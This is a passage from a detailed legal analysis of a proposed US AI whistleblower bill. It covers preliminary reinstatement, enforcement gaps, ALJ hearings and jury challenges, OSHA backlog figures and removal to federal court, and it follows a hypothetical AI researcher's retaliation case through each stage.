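Gitau and colleagues propose that if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her protected report, the law should presume that the report was the reason, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. They take the idea from the California law SB 497. This period is separate from the 90 days for filing a complaint. For the researcher it would run from 22 February to 23 May 2027, so the presumption would cover her dismissal in both versions of the case.

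In the strong version, the presumption would add almost nothing, because nine days and good reviews already support the inference. In the weak version, it would help her show a connection, but her company would still have the same defense on the same evidence. The presumption would help most when a worker has suspicious timing but no documents and the company will not produce any. OSHA may now draw an inference against such a company, but under the presumption a company that stayed silent would lose on causation. That would be a real gain, because OSHA has no subpoena power in these cases.

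The proposed sentence has two drafting problems, though. First, it does not specify how strong the employer's rebuttal must be. In federal court, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would then require the employer only to produce some evidence, and the burden of persuasion would stay where it was. One manager's testimony about the employee's performance could be enough. Second, the sentence creates a presumption that the employer acted "because of" the report, and a company might argue that it can rebut this by showing that the report was only one of several reasons. Under the current bill, making that argument amounts to admitting that the report contributed. Congress could avoid both problems by presuming that the report was a contributing factor and leaving the clear and convincing standard unchanged.

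The 90-day presumption also starts too early for workers who report to a regulator in confidence. If the company learned of the February report only when the regulator called in June, and dismissed the researcher the next day, the presumption would already have lapsed. Counting from the day the employer learned of the report would fix that, although the worker would then have to prove the date. Employers will object that a worker who expects to be dismissed could file a report to gain 90 days of protection. But employers could still use their reviews and improvement plans as evidence, and the worker would still need a reasonable belief in what she reported.

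### The order to take her back at once

If OSHA finds merit in a complaint about a dismissal, its preliminary order will normally require the employer to take the worker back. An objection from either side suspends the rest of the order, including back pay, but not the reinstatement, which takes effect when the company receives the order.

The bill's text allows relief before a worker has won, although Gitau and colleagues describe relief as available only afterward. The bill adopts the AIR21 procedure except where it provides otherwise, and nothing in it cancels preliminary orders. An employer could argue that the bill's own relief clause, which concerns a worker who has won, replaces AIR21's early remedy. But AMLA has the same structure, and OSHA lists it among the laws under which it generally must order preliminary reinstatement. The Initiative's account of what happens in practice is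 better supported, because companies have refused to obey these orders and courts have declined to enforce them.

Before OSHA orders early reinstatement, it must tell the employer the substance of the evidence and give it a chance to respond. The Supreme Court set this condition in *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), a trucking case, when it allowed reinstatement before a full hearing. OSHA therefore sends the company a due process letter with the evidence, including witness statements with identifying details removed. If it cannot disguise a witness this way, as may happen in a small team, it sends a summary instead. The company has ten days to reply in writing, meet the investigator and offer statements from its own witnesses.

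An AI company will say that it cannot give someone it distrusts access to its models. Under an exception in the AIR21 regulations, early reinstatement is not appropriate if the employer establishes that the worker is a security risk. The bill borrows the AIR21 statute but not its regulations, though laboratories would surely ask for a similar exception when the department wrote rules for the new law. The investigator could also order front pay instead of reinstatement, but the manual reserves this for rare cases, such as extreme hostility between the worker and the employer or a job that no longer exists.

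Early reinstatement matters most to foreign workers. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Even if OSHA met its 60-day deadline, a reinstatement order would arrive as her time ran out. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorization and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending, for workers who make a credible showing of retaliation. This would help these workers more than any order at the end of an investigation.

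### Whether a court will enforce the order

In October 2022 OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two scientists, Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, under SOX. EHS Daily Advisor reported that the company had dismissed them because it suspected them of leaking information to the *Wall Street Journal*. ExxonMobil objected and did not take them back, so they asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order. The court dismissed their case for lack of jurisdiction, and the Third Circuit agreed in *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil* (2024).

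Paragraph (2) of the borrowed AIR21 section covers preliminary orders, and paragraph (3) covers final ones. The provisions that let the Secretary of Labor or the worker seek enforcement in court mention only orders "issued under paragraph (3)". On a plain reading, Congress required employers to obey preliminary orders but gave no court the power to enforce them.

The argument for enforcement is that without it the early remedy is pointless. Congress expressly provided that an objection does not stay reinstatement, and a company that can safely ignore the order has in effect stayed it. Paragraph (2) also requires the Secretary to grant in a preliminary order the relief described in paragraph (3), so one can treat the order as resting on both paragraphs. OSHA still tells its investigators that the department may sue to enforce these orders.

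Earlier appeals had not settled whether federal courts can enforce a preliminary reinstatement order. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit refused to uphold an injunction enforcing one, but its three judges wrote separately. One found no jurisdiction to enforce the order, another thought that OSHA had not given the company enough notice of the evidence, and the third would have enforced the order. In 2010 a federal judge in Tennessee ordered a bank to take back its chief financial officer, and the Sixth Circuit suspended that order while the bank appealed.

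The wording favors the employers, mainly because Congress has written it differently elsewhere. The enforcement clause in the trucking law at issue in *Brock* covers both preliminary and final orders. None of these rulings binds the federal courts in California, where most American frontier laboratories have their headquarters, but a company there would have good reason to object, keep the researcher out and see whether anyone sued. If it did not object, the order would become final after 30 days and a court could enforce it. Objecting takes one letter and removes the immediate threat of enforcement.

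Ignoring the order could still be expensive. Back pay accrues until the worker turns down a genuine offer of her job or something else ends it, and the bill doubles the amount. A company that refuses to take the researcher back for two years and then loses would owe four years' pay for that period, minus adjustments for what she earned elsewhere. A large laboratory may decide that keeping her out is worth the money.

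Gitau and colleagues propose adopting a provision of California's Labor Code that lets the state's Labor Commissioner, on finding reasonable cause, ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. This would avoid the problem in *Gulden*, because the order would come from a judge, who can punish a company for contempt. But the worker would depend on the government to bring the case, and the department may have other priorities. California also lets whistleblowers ask a court for such an injunction themselves, and the federal bill would need to do the same for workers to seek one without the department. A smaller change would be to extend AIR21's enforcement provisions, as the bill borrows them, to orders under paragraph (2).

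Neither change would get the researcher back to work while OSHA was still investigating. But under the federal Mine Act, which the proposal also cites as a precedent, a miner can return to work temporarily once the Labor Department finds that the complaint is not frivolous and a federal review commission orders it. This can happen well before anyone decides whether retaliation probably occurred.

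## Hearings and appeals inside the Labor Department

If OSHA finds no reasonable cause and dismisses the researcher's complaint in a letter she receives on 15 September 2027, she has until Friday, 15 October to object. If she doesn't, the dismissal becomes the Secretary of Labor's final order, and she loses both the agency case and the right to sue.

### Thirty days to object

A whistleblower can object with one short letter. Under OSHA's manual, she must send it to the department's Chief Administrative Law Judge, with copies to OSHA's regional administrator and the other parties. She does not need new evidence.

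The researcher can lose her claim by not objecting to OSHA's letter, even if she is already free to sue. If she filed on 3 March, she has been able to sue since the end of August, so she may think the letter ends a stage she no longer needs and spend the autumn looking for a trial lawyer. If she finds one in November without having objected, it is too late. If she filed on 1 June, she cannot sue until 28 November, and only an objection will preserve her claim for the six weeks before then.

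A lawyer could still make two arguments for her. The first is that the kick-out opens when the Secretary has issued no final decision "within 180 days", and her dismissal became final on day 226. The second is that AIR21's text makes only an unopposed "preliminary order" final, and OSHA issues no such order when it dismisses a complaint. The department rejects both arguments in its rules for similar laws. Those rules also treat unopposed findings as final, and the department holds that a worker cannot go to court after a final decision, however late it came. Most judges would probably agree, because otherwise a worker could ignore a final order and start again in federal court.

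Objecting to an OSHA dismissal can preserve a worker's right to sue, as a recent trucking case shows. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* describes a claim against Prime Logistics by a worker named Christopher. He already had the right to sue when OSHA dismissed the claim on 16 September 2025. He objected to the dismissal and filed suit in Illinois the following April. He also missed a conference with the ALJ and emailed proof of the lawsuit to the wrong address, so the ALJ dismissed his case as a sanction before correcting the mistake. In July 2026 the ARB closed the agency case because the lawsuit had removed it from the department's jurisdiction.

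A worker who wins at OSHA may still need to object to part of the findings. If OSHA finds against the laboratory but clears the staffing firm in the same document, she must object to the second conclusion to keep the firm in the case. If OSHA sets her back pay too low and nobody objects, that figure stands.

### The hearing

The ALJ considers the case from scratch and OSHA normally takes no further part, so even a worker whose complaint OSHA found to have merit must prove her case herself, to a higher standard than before. The researcher must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The test for the company's defense stays the same.

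Her main gain is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn interviews from the other, and the ALJ can penalize a refusal. In a SOX case brought by two former Comcast executives, the ALJ ordered the company to produce financial and accounting records and to make two top executives available for questioning, according to XM's *Comcast sues US Labor Department to shut down whistleblower case*. OSHA could not have compelled any of that. The ALJ can also penalize workers, and in April 2026 one dismissed a SOX complaint against Moderna because the worker had disobeyed orders to take part in discovery and sit for a deposition.

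Testimony and records are harder to get from people outside the company. Neither AIR21's procedure nor the bill mentions subpoenas, and ALJs may conclude that they can't issue them. law.co's *Centerline Logistics Corp. v. United States Department of Labor* (2026) reprints a ruling about a tugboat captain's case in which the ALJ refused to allow subpoenas for outside witnesses and records. The captain sued under a maritime law, so another ALJ might decide differently under the AI bill. AI researchers change employers often, so the colleague who saw the manager's message may be working at a rival laboratory by the time of the hearing. A federal court could order him to testify.

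Looser evidence rules make up for some of this. Under the department's AIR21 rules, the formal rules of evidence do not apply, though the ALJ can exclude irrelevant or repetitive evidence. If the colleague will only write an unsworn letter about what the manager told him, the ALJ can admit it and decide how much to believe it. A federal judge would usually keep the letter from the jury.

An ALJ can decide a case without a hearing when the facts are not in dispute. An anesthesiologist lost an AIR21 claim this way. The anesthesiologist's hospital belonged to a health system that part-owned an air ambulance company, and the ALJ held that this did not make the hospital an airline. The ARB agreed in July 2026. An AI company's best chance of a similar early win may be an exclusion in the U.S. Senate text, which leaves out of the term "artificial system" any "common commercial product" with AI embedded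 in it, such as a word processor. A worker who reported a danger in an office program's writing assistant would have to overcome that exclusion. She could reply that the bill also defines artificial intelligence as a set of techniques, including machine learning, and that this definition does not depend on the term "artificial system".

### Two levels of appeal

The losing side can petition the ARB. Under SOX the deadline is 14 days from the ALJ's decision, and the department would probably set a similar one for the AI law. If nobody petitions, the ALJ's decision becomes final, so missing a deadline can again end a worker's case. OSHA has to tell people about their right to object, but an ALJ doesn't have to mention the right to appeal. The Moderna worker's petition arrived eight days late because a lawyer had misunderstood the rules, and the ARB refused to excuse the delay.

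The ARB decides legal questions afresh but accepts an ALJ's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion. It rarely reviews a case before the ALJ has finished with it.

An ALJ can rule differently on different employer actions in the same case, as in *Hukman v. American Airlines*, which the ARB decided in July 2026. Hukman, a customer service agent, had reported false passenger counts on flights with weight limits. She had also accused coworkers of bugging the airport and practicing witchcraft. The airline sent her for a psychiatric examination, put her on unpaid leave while it waited for the results, and eventually treated her as having resigned. The ALJ found that her safety reports had contributed to the airline's actions. But the airline proved that it would have required the examination and ended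 her employment anyway, though not that it would have withheld her pay before the results came in. Both sides appealed, and the ARB upheld the whole decision. More than 13 years after complaining, Hukman won back pay for roughly two months, $2,000 in compensatory damages and her litigation costs.

Since 2020, the Secretary of Labor has also been able to review ARB decisions personally. A political appointee could therefore influence a dispute between a whistleblower and an AI company that has either close ties to the government or a bad relationship with it.

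After the department's final decision, the loser has 60 days to go to a federal court of appeals, in the circuit where the retaliation happened or where the worker lived at the time. The judges also defer to findings of fact, but they no longer defer to the department on what a statute means. They would decide for themselves what it means to "appropriately respond" to a danger. If the ALJ had believed the manager's account of why he dismissed the researcher, the judges would almost certainly let that finding stand.

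### An ALJ or a jury

Once the 180 days have passed, the researcher can choose between an ALJ and a federal jury.

| | ALJ hearing | Jury trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No filing fee; a non-lawyer may represent the worker | Filing fee; she needs a lawyer or must represent herself |
| Outside witnesses | The ALJ may be unable to compel them | The court can compel most of them |
| Evidence | Relaxed rules, including on hearsay | Federal Rules of Evidence |
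| Publicity | Public, but reporters seldom notice | Public, with more press interest |
| Decision | Written reasons | Usually a bare verdict |
| Money | Double back pay; usually modest sums for distress | Double back pay; larger sums for distress are possible |

The Labor Department forum is cheaper than federal court, but a complainant can lose her chosen representative there. An ALJ barred one SOX complainant's non-lawyer representative after he sent her former employer, Family Dollar, at least 84 emails totaling more than 500 pages.

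ALJs know retaliation law well, though few will know anything about machine learning. Their experience matters because a worker who wins at trial can later lose the verdict over how the judge worded the contributing-factor test for the jury, as Trevor Murray did. An ALJ has no jury to instruct, and if the ALJ misstates the test, the ARB can send the case back for a new decision, often without a new hearing. This helps a worker with good documents and an undramatic story, but a worker whose manager mocked her warnings in writing may do better with a jury.

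Employers have spent the past two years trying to avoid hearings before administrative law judges (ALJs), although an AI company has reasons to prefer them to federal court. The hearings attract less attention, and they are run by an ALJ who can issue protective orders for confidential material and is unlikely to be angry about AI.

### The claim to a jury

Their main argument comes from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud before its own judges, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in suits at common law. Under the test described in the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), a court first asks whether the claim is legal in nature, looking mainly at the remedy. Fines are a legal remedy because they punish. Orders that restore what someone lost are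 often equitable remedies, which judges historically issued without a jury. If the claim is legal, the court then asks whether it falls under an exception for "public rights", which Congress may assign to an agency.

To an employer, a retaliation claim seems clearly to belong in an ordinary court, because one private party wants money from another over a dismissal, and those courts regularly hear such disputes.

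So far, courts have mostly sided with the department on the remedy. In 2015 Craig Watts, a North Carolina poultry farmer, filed a retaliation complaint against Perdue Farms under a food safety law with a procedure much like SOX's. Perdue sued to stop his hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina (2025) refused a preliminary injunction, and in March 2026 Judge Louise Flanagan rejected the challenge. She reasoned that all the remedies aimed to restore the status quo, since the law limited relief to what the worker had lost, as quoted in The Dissenter's *Court Rejects Perdue's Effort To Dismantle Whistleblower Review*. A federal court in Virginia had reached the same result in Comcast's suit against the department in September 2025 (Law360, *Comcast Corporation et al v. United States Department Of Labor et al*). The Comcast ruling is the closer precedent, because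 SOX also takes its procedure from AIR21. Neither ruling binds other courts.

The AI bill would make this defense harder because it doubles back pay. A researcher who lost $400,000 in salary would be owed $800,000, and a company would call the second half a penalty because it goes beyond what she lost. The department could answer that doubling compensates for harm that is hard to prove, as the Supreme Court said of doubled wages in 1945. That would address the penalty objection, but compensation for unmeasured harm is still damages, and damages are a legal remedy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, makes a similar point about the National Labor Relations Board. It argues that even if back pay is equitable, orders to cover knock-on losses such as credit card late fees are not.

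So the department would have to rely on public rights, where it has decent arguments. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which *Jarkesy* left standing, the Court allowed an agency to impose workplace safety fines because Congress had created duties unknown to the common law. In 1937 the Court upheld back pay orders by the National Labor Relations Board on much the same ground. Retaliation claims are also modern, and an employer in 1791 would not have faced one for dismissing a worker who wrote to the authorities.

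But some whistleblower claims resemble older kinds of lawsuits more than others do. In *Sun Valley Orchards*, the Third Circuit held that the Labor Department could not pursue a farm before the department's own judges over housing and kitchen access the farm had promised to visa workers, because the case resembled a breach-of-contract suit. If the researcher's company had also withheld vested equity after her report, its lawyers would make the same argument about her claim. The Comcast executives' lawyer argued that *Jarkesy* probably did not apply because the department had not brought their claim. That may be a mistake, because a dispute between two private parties is the kind that least resembles a public right.

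The department's position is even weaker in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit held in March 2026, in a case about Intuit's advertising, that disputes over private rights belong in the federal courts even when the remedy is equitable, so the reasoning that defeated Perdue would not be enough in those states.

The Supreme Court heard *Sun Valley* on 10 November 2026, and the justices seemed divided, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The Court should decide by early July 2027, well before the researcher has to choose whether to object. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026) lists two questions. The first is whether the Constitution bars the department from collecting money from these employers through its own hearings. A broad ruling against the department on this question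 could end ALJ awards to whistleblowers. The second is whether the visa statute authorizes those hearings. A loss on that question alone would not affect whistleblower cases, because AIR21 expressly directs the Secretary to hold hearings and order relief.

Only the worker can use the kick-out, so it does not solve the problem. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let the accused party move a case to court too, so that anyone who stayed at the agency would have consented to having the case heard there. Even without that change, if a court ended ALJ hearings, an AI researcher could still take her claim to a jury, while an airline worker under AIR21 would have nowhere else to bring a claim.

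### Who can dismiss an ALJ

The second challenge is to the judges' protection from removal. The government can remove an ALJ only if a separate board finds good cause, and Congress also protected that board's members from dismissal. Employers argue that these two layers of protection give the President too little control. The Justice Department agreed in February 2025 and stopped defending the arrangement.

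Courts in the Fifth Circuit have stopped cases on the basis of this argument. In December 2025, Judge Sim Lake in Texas halted a whistleblower proceeding against the pipeline company Kinder Morgan (*Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). He had paused a discrimination case before a Labor Department ALJ a year earlier. Between those two rulings, the Fifth Circuit upheld injunctions against the National Labor Relations Board in a case involving SpaceX (Hiller, *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Is Likely Unconstitutional*, 2025).

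Courts elsewhere usually ask whether the protection from removal affected the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2026) refused to halt a labor board case because the employers had not shown that anyone's protection from removal by the President had affected it. In August 2026 Judge Beryl Howell refused to stop the tugboat captain's hearing in *Centerline*, and listed similar rulings from the District of Columbia, Fourth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits. The company had waited more than two years to sue, and could still ask for a new hearing if it lost. She did not decide whether the hearing was constitutional.

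The most relevant decision for a laboratory in San Francisco is an older one, *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the removal protections of Labor Department ALJs in a black lung benefits case. A company there would struggle to get an injunction on this ground unless the Supreme Court intervened. An employer in Houston or Austin could probably get one, and the researcher would then have to choose between waiting for the challenge to end and taking her case to a jury.

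## How long cases take, and why the Labor Department falls behind

The researcher's case would probably take two and a half to three and a half years to go all the way through the Labor Department, even if nobody challenges the hearings in court. AIR21 sets deadlines for OSHA's findings and the final order but not for the wait for a hearing, which is now the longest part.

The newest figures come from OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* and the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, which covers the ALJs and the ARB. The department sent both to Congress with its budget request, and their latest results are for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. Older figures come from the department's own Office of Inspector General (OIG) and from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

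| Stage | Limit in AIR21 | Newest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA investigation | 60 days | Open cases were 151 days old on average in 2025 | Average time to close: 150 days (2010 audit), 238 (2015 audit), 279 (early 2020) |
| ALJ | None | 14 months in 2025; 22 projected for 2027 | About 9 months on average in 2007 |
| ARB | 120 days from the end of the hearing | 8.8 months on average in 2025; 12 projected for 2027 | From 1 month to 5½ years in 2007 |

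If the researcher objects to OSHA's dismissal of her complaint on 15 October 2027, and the ALJ takes 14 months and the ARB nine, she gets a final decision in September 2029. If they take the 22 and 12 months that the department projects, she gets it in August 2030. Both dates assume that OSHA dismissed her complaint by mid-September 2027. If she filed on the day she lost her job, OSHA would have taken 196 days, which is slow by AIR21's standard but quick for OSHA.

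### What the averages measure

OSHA's 151 days is the average age of cases that were still open, not the average time a case takes from start to finish. If the workload is steady, the average time to close is at most about 300 days. It would be that long if every case took equally long, because the average open case would be about halfway through. It would be shorter if most cases closed quickly and a few dragged on for years, because the old cases would raise the average age of those still open.

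The 279-day figure comes from the Department of Labor OIG's *OSHA Needs to Improve Its Handling of Whistleblower Complaints During the Pandemic* (2020) and covers closed cases. Because 279 days is below the 300-day ceiling, the 151-day figure does not prove that OSHA has become faster since 2020.

The evidence of progress over a single year is better. The average age of open cases fell from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025, after OSHA formed two "Tiger Teams" to work through old cases that had piled up in some regions. The teams cut the backlog of the oldest cases by 24 percent. But closing the oldest cases lowers the average age even if new complaints move no faster.

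OSHA does not seem to expect the improvement to last. For 2026, it set a target average age of 260 days and planned to complete 2,574 investigations, down from 3,245 in 2025. If it opened as many cases as in 2025, its number of open cases would grow by almost 800 over the year, although its target was no growth.

The 14-month figure for the ALJs is also an estimate. At the end of fiscal 2025 they had 725 open cases in the category that includes whistleblower complaints, and they had decided 631 during the year. At that pace, clearing the docket would take just under 14 months. The category also includes other cases, such as wage disputes, so a whistleblower's wait may differ somewhat.

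The projected 22 months for 2027 comes from the same calculation, with 925 open cases and 500 decisions a year. The department expects fewer decisions because the same judges also handle injury claims from civilian contractors on overseas military work, which rose from fewer than 1,000 a year as recently as 2016 to almost 8,800 in 2025. Still, the judges decided more cases in the whistleblower category in 2025 than the 400 the department had expected.

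The ARB's average of 8.8 months covers finished appeals, but its backlog is growing. The board received 58 appeals in 2023 and 94 in 2025, when it closed 73. At that pace, the 84 appeals pending at the end of 2025 would take about 14 months to close.

### Cases per investigator

In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352 of them, meaning that it opened a case and notified both sides. Conn Maciel Carey puts the average from 2018 to 2023 at 3,027 docketed complaints a year. OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from 145 full-time positions in 2023 to 114 in 2025.

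That makes about 29 new cases per staff member in 2025, compared with about 21 when the earlier average is divided by the 2023 staff. The increase may be smaller, because another table in OSHA's budget document lists the actual 2025 staff as 141, or about 24 cases each. Both tables list 114 staff for 2026.

In 2020, three investigators and a regional supervisor told the Department of Labor OIG that an investigator should have no more than 20 cases open at once. Investigators reported loads of 19 to 45, depending on the region. We need to know how long cases stay open to compare the 29 cases that arrive over a year with the recommended maximum of 20 open at once.

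In early 2020, 77 of OSHA's roughly 120 whistleblower staff were investigators. If the proportion is the same today, the current staff of 114 would include about 73 investigators, each getting about 46 new cases a year. An investigator would have about 23 cases open at any time if each case took six months, about 35 if each took 279 days, and only seven or eight if each took AIR21's 60 days.

So a slow program makes its own caseloads heavier. But working faster takes more than discipline, since an investigator with 46 cases a year has about five working days for each. Investigators spend some of those days screening complaints that OSHA never dockets. They told the auditors that when complaints jumped in 2020, they put off work on open cases to screen the new ones.

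The limit of 20 may also be too high. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) reports that regional officials said an investigator could reasonably manage between 5 and 12 open cases, depending on the type. The national average was then 16.

Officials told GAO that one SOX case took as much work as two to six cases under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Investigators had to learn financial terminology and do legal research with few precedents, and the employers were often large corporations with many lawyers. A complaint against an AI laboratory would have the same problems, except that investigators would have to learn machine learning terminology instead of financial terminology.

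More staff would only partly fix the delays. Four-fifths of the investigators in GAO's survey said their caseload was at least a moderate obstacle to finishing on time, but about three-quarters said the same of the employer's lawyers, and over half said it of the worker's lawyers. Lawyers ask for extensions to do their own investigating, and settlement talks also take time. A researcher who wants a quick decision can help a little by not asking for extensions.

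### What the auditors found

Auditors have reported late investigations since 1988, when GAO looked at complaints from truck drivers. The inspector general reported the same problem under two other laws in 2001.

In its 2009 review, GAO could not determine how long investigations took because OSHA's records were too poor. In one region, none of the closing dates in the database matched the files. GAO's staff pulled 30 files in three regions and could work out the dates for 20 of them. The seven SOX cases among these took between 89 and 320 days, so all of them missed the 60-day limit. OSHA officials said they judged the program by a 90-day average across all the laws because they thought 90 days was the most reasonable of the various limits.

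The ARB's records were no better. GAO obtained the files of 109 appeals that the board closed in 2007. The ten AIR21 appeals with known dates took from 15 months to five and a half years. Board officials told GAO that six to eight months would be more realistic than the legal limit.

GAO recommended more accurate data and closer oversight. OSHA questioned whether it needed a recommendation to ensure that program audits were finished, and GAO reworded it to ask for interim milestones. The ARB agreed that it needed accurate data but did not say what it would do. In an August 2010 follow-up, *Whistleblower Protection*, GAO still found that regions used different standards for screening out complaints and that the national office had no access to accurate data or case files.

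Five years after its audit of the quality of the program's investigations, the Department of Labor OIG (2015) concluded that OSHA ran the program better than before, but that its reviews of complaints were still not consistently complete, sufficient or timely. The Washington Examiner's *Inspector general* reported that the auditors counted 4,475 investigations over about a year and a half from October 2012, with an average length of 238 days. That was 88 days longer than in 2010.

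The August 2020 report covered the first months of the pandemic. OSHA received 4,101 complaints from February to May 2020, 30 percent more than in the same months of 2019. The auditors relied on OSHA's own unaudited data and interviewed only four field staff, so the report gives better evidence of the number of complaints than of the causes of delay. Investigators had closed 252 of the cases they opened in those four months, in 42 days on average, but 881 others were still open, so that average covers only the quickest cases.

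OSHA agreed with all three recommendations, which were to fill five vacancies, consider extending a faster screening process to every region, and spread complaints more evenly among investigators. Its acting head, Loren Sweatt, said staff were screening pandemic complaints in ten days on average, against a planned 13, according to Law360. That addressed screening, but the long delays come after it. The Department of Labor OIG has since marked the recommendations closed, but OSHA had 114 positions in 2026, fewer than the staff of 120 that worried the auditors in 2020.

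A report published three months later matters most to AI workers because it covers the region that includes California. The Secretary of Labor asked for the audit after a former OSHA investigator alleged that the San Francisco region was failing workers who complained to it. The Department of Labor OIG's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) found that 88 percent of the sampled cases had run past the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days.

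Schweller (2020), in *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*, describes a sample of 75 cases from October 2010 to September 2018, of which only nine met the deadline. The extra time did not ensure quality. In 72 of the 75 cases, investigators fell short on at least one of eight essential steps, most often the supervisor's review or contact with the worker.

The auditors found no evidence of misconduct. They attributed the results partly to caseloads about twice the national average, which were still 57 percent above average in fiscal 2018, after OSHA had taken steps to reduce the backlog. In the spring of 2020 the region's five investigators received 94 complaints each in four months, compared with 53 nationally. OSHA accepted the recommendations, which included tracking each case so that supervisors would notice stalled ones. It had also accepted a 2015 recommendation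 to balance speed against quality, but the auditors found that it still had not done so.

If the researcher's investigation in San Francisco ran 634 days past AIR21's limit, she would get OSHA's findings in late January 2029. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the sample goes back to 2010, and OSHA moved old cases between regions before the pandemic and rebalanced its teams again in 2025. But OSHA's budget document has no regional figures, so a worker in California cannot tell whether her region has caught up. The right to leave for federal court after 180 days matters more to her than to someone in a region with a short queue.

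### The plan for an Office of Civil Rights

The plan to move enforcement of 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower laws to a new Office of Civil Rights is partly a response to these delays. The new office would presumably enforce an AI law too. OSHA would keep 76 staff. The new office would have 110, including the 38 positions from OSHA, and would also handle discrimination complaints from the department's own employees, equal opportunity in federally funded job programs, and federal contractors' duties toward veterans and disabled workers.

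The Department of Labor argues that the new office could more easily hire and train investigators who know particular laws, including the complex financial ones. It also says the other 24 laws have significantly increased the time OSHA takes to handle its own safety cases.

A new law might bring only a handful of AI complaints a year, too few to justify hiring a specialist, although an investigator who had seen several disputes about model testing would know which records to ask for. The department also plans to cross-train employees across all of the office's programs to improve efficiency, and an investigator who spends half the week on contractors' hiring of veterans will not become an expert on SOX or AI.

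The new office would be short of people if its cases took even twice the effort of a safety case. It would get a third of the staff and the cases under the 24 laws, which are about 30 percent of OSHA's complaints. Those cases would make up 46 percent of the work if each took twice the effort of a safety case, and 72 percent if each took six times the effort. Officials gave GAO those multiples for SOX cases, and some of the others, such as truck drivers' complaints, are probably simpler.

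Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, made this point more bluntly in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). He called the plan an exercise in "boxology" and predicted that the cases sent to the smaller office were "going to rot". He proposed giving OSHA the money to deal with its backlog.

Some complaints fall under both kinds of law. If the researcher reported a hazard to laboratory staff and a danger from the model, one OSHA investigator can now look into both claims. After the move, the safety claim would stay at OSHA and the AI claim would go to the other office. The company might have to answer two sets of questions, and the investigator on the AI claim might never see what OSHA had obtained by subpoena. Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department has not explained whether the two offices would share such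 cases.

The Secretary of Labor probably does not need Congress to make the change. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the Secretary can reassign these cases, much as an order in the Federal Register (2002) gave the SOX cases to OSHA. Money is a bigger obstacle. Trump has proposed cutting the department's budget for 2027, though Congress turned down similar cuts for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026).

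The move does not seem to have happened by the summer of 2026. On 30 July, OSHA was still reminding workers of their rights under federal whistleblower laws, including protection for reports unrelated to safety (Occupational Health & Safety, *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department has transferred any cases since fiscal 2027 began on 1 October.

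A transfer in mid-2027 would come at the worst time for the researcher. Her complaint would be a few months old, and a new investigator in an office still writing its procedures might have to start the case over. In the long run, a well-staffed specialist office could serve AI workers better than OSHA does, but 38 positions and a cross-training plan are unlikely to create one.

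## Moving the case to federal court after 180 days

If the researcher files her complaint on 1 June 2027, she can take it to federal court from 29 November, provided the Labor Department has not issued a final decision by the end of 28 November, the 180th day. At its recent pace, the department will still be well over a year away from a decision. If she had filed on 3 March, the day she lost her job, she could have sued from 31 August. She doesn't need anyone's permission to move the case, but she has to meet four conditions, all of which companies have contested.

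### The four conditions

A whistleblower can move her case to federal court only if she first filed a timely complaint with the Labor Department. In September 2025 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a SOX suit by a former anti-money-laundering officer at Sezzle, a payments company, because she had never taken the claim to OSHA, according to Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims*.

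Sending the complaint to the wrong office can also get the lawsuit dismissed. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest*, which collects rulings up to January 2015, includes a 2013 case from Washington State in which a judge dismissed a worker's suit because he had complained to the Secretary of Labor but not to OSHA, although SOX calls for a complaint to the Secretary. Ten years earlier, a judge in Texas had accepted a complaint that a worker's lawyer sent by courier to the Secretary's building. The AI bill has the same wording as SOX on this point, so the researcher should file with OSHA.

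The complaint limits what a worker can later sue over, even when the retaliation comes after she files. A worker named Willis complained in April 2003 that his employer had threatened to dismiss him and taken away some of his duties. The employer dismissed him in May 2004, but he could not sue over the dismissal because he never reported it to OSHA.

Courts have been more lenient about whom a complaint lists as a respondent. In *Jones v. SouthPeak* (2015), the complaint listed only the company but accused its chief executive and its chairman in the text. The Fourth Circuit let the worker sue both men because the complaint had made clear that she was accusing them personally. Judges in Illinois and Georgia had earlier dismissed claims against managers in similar situations.

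The second condition is the 180-day wait. One SOX plaintiff argued that she could sue after 60 days because OSHA had missed its deadline for findings, and a federal judge in Alabama found the argument senseless. Under other laws, the wait differs. Nuclear workers have to wait a year. OSHA's *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints* lets workers who report breaches of the Affordable Care Act's insurance rules sue within 90 days of receiving OSHA's findings, or after 210 days without a final decision. The AI bill doesn't let the researcher sue on receiving findings, so she has to wait the full 180 days even if OSHA rejects her complaint sooner.

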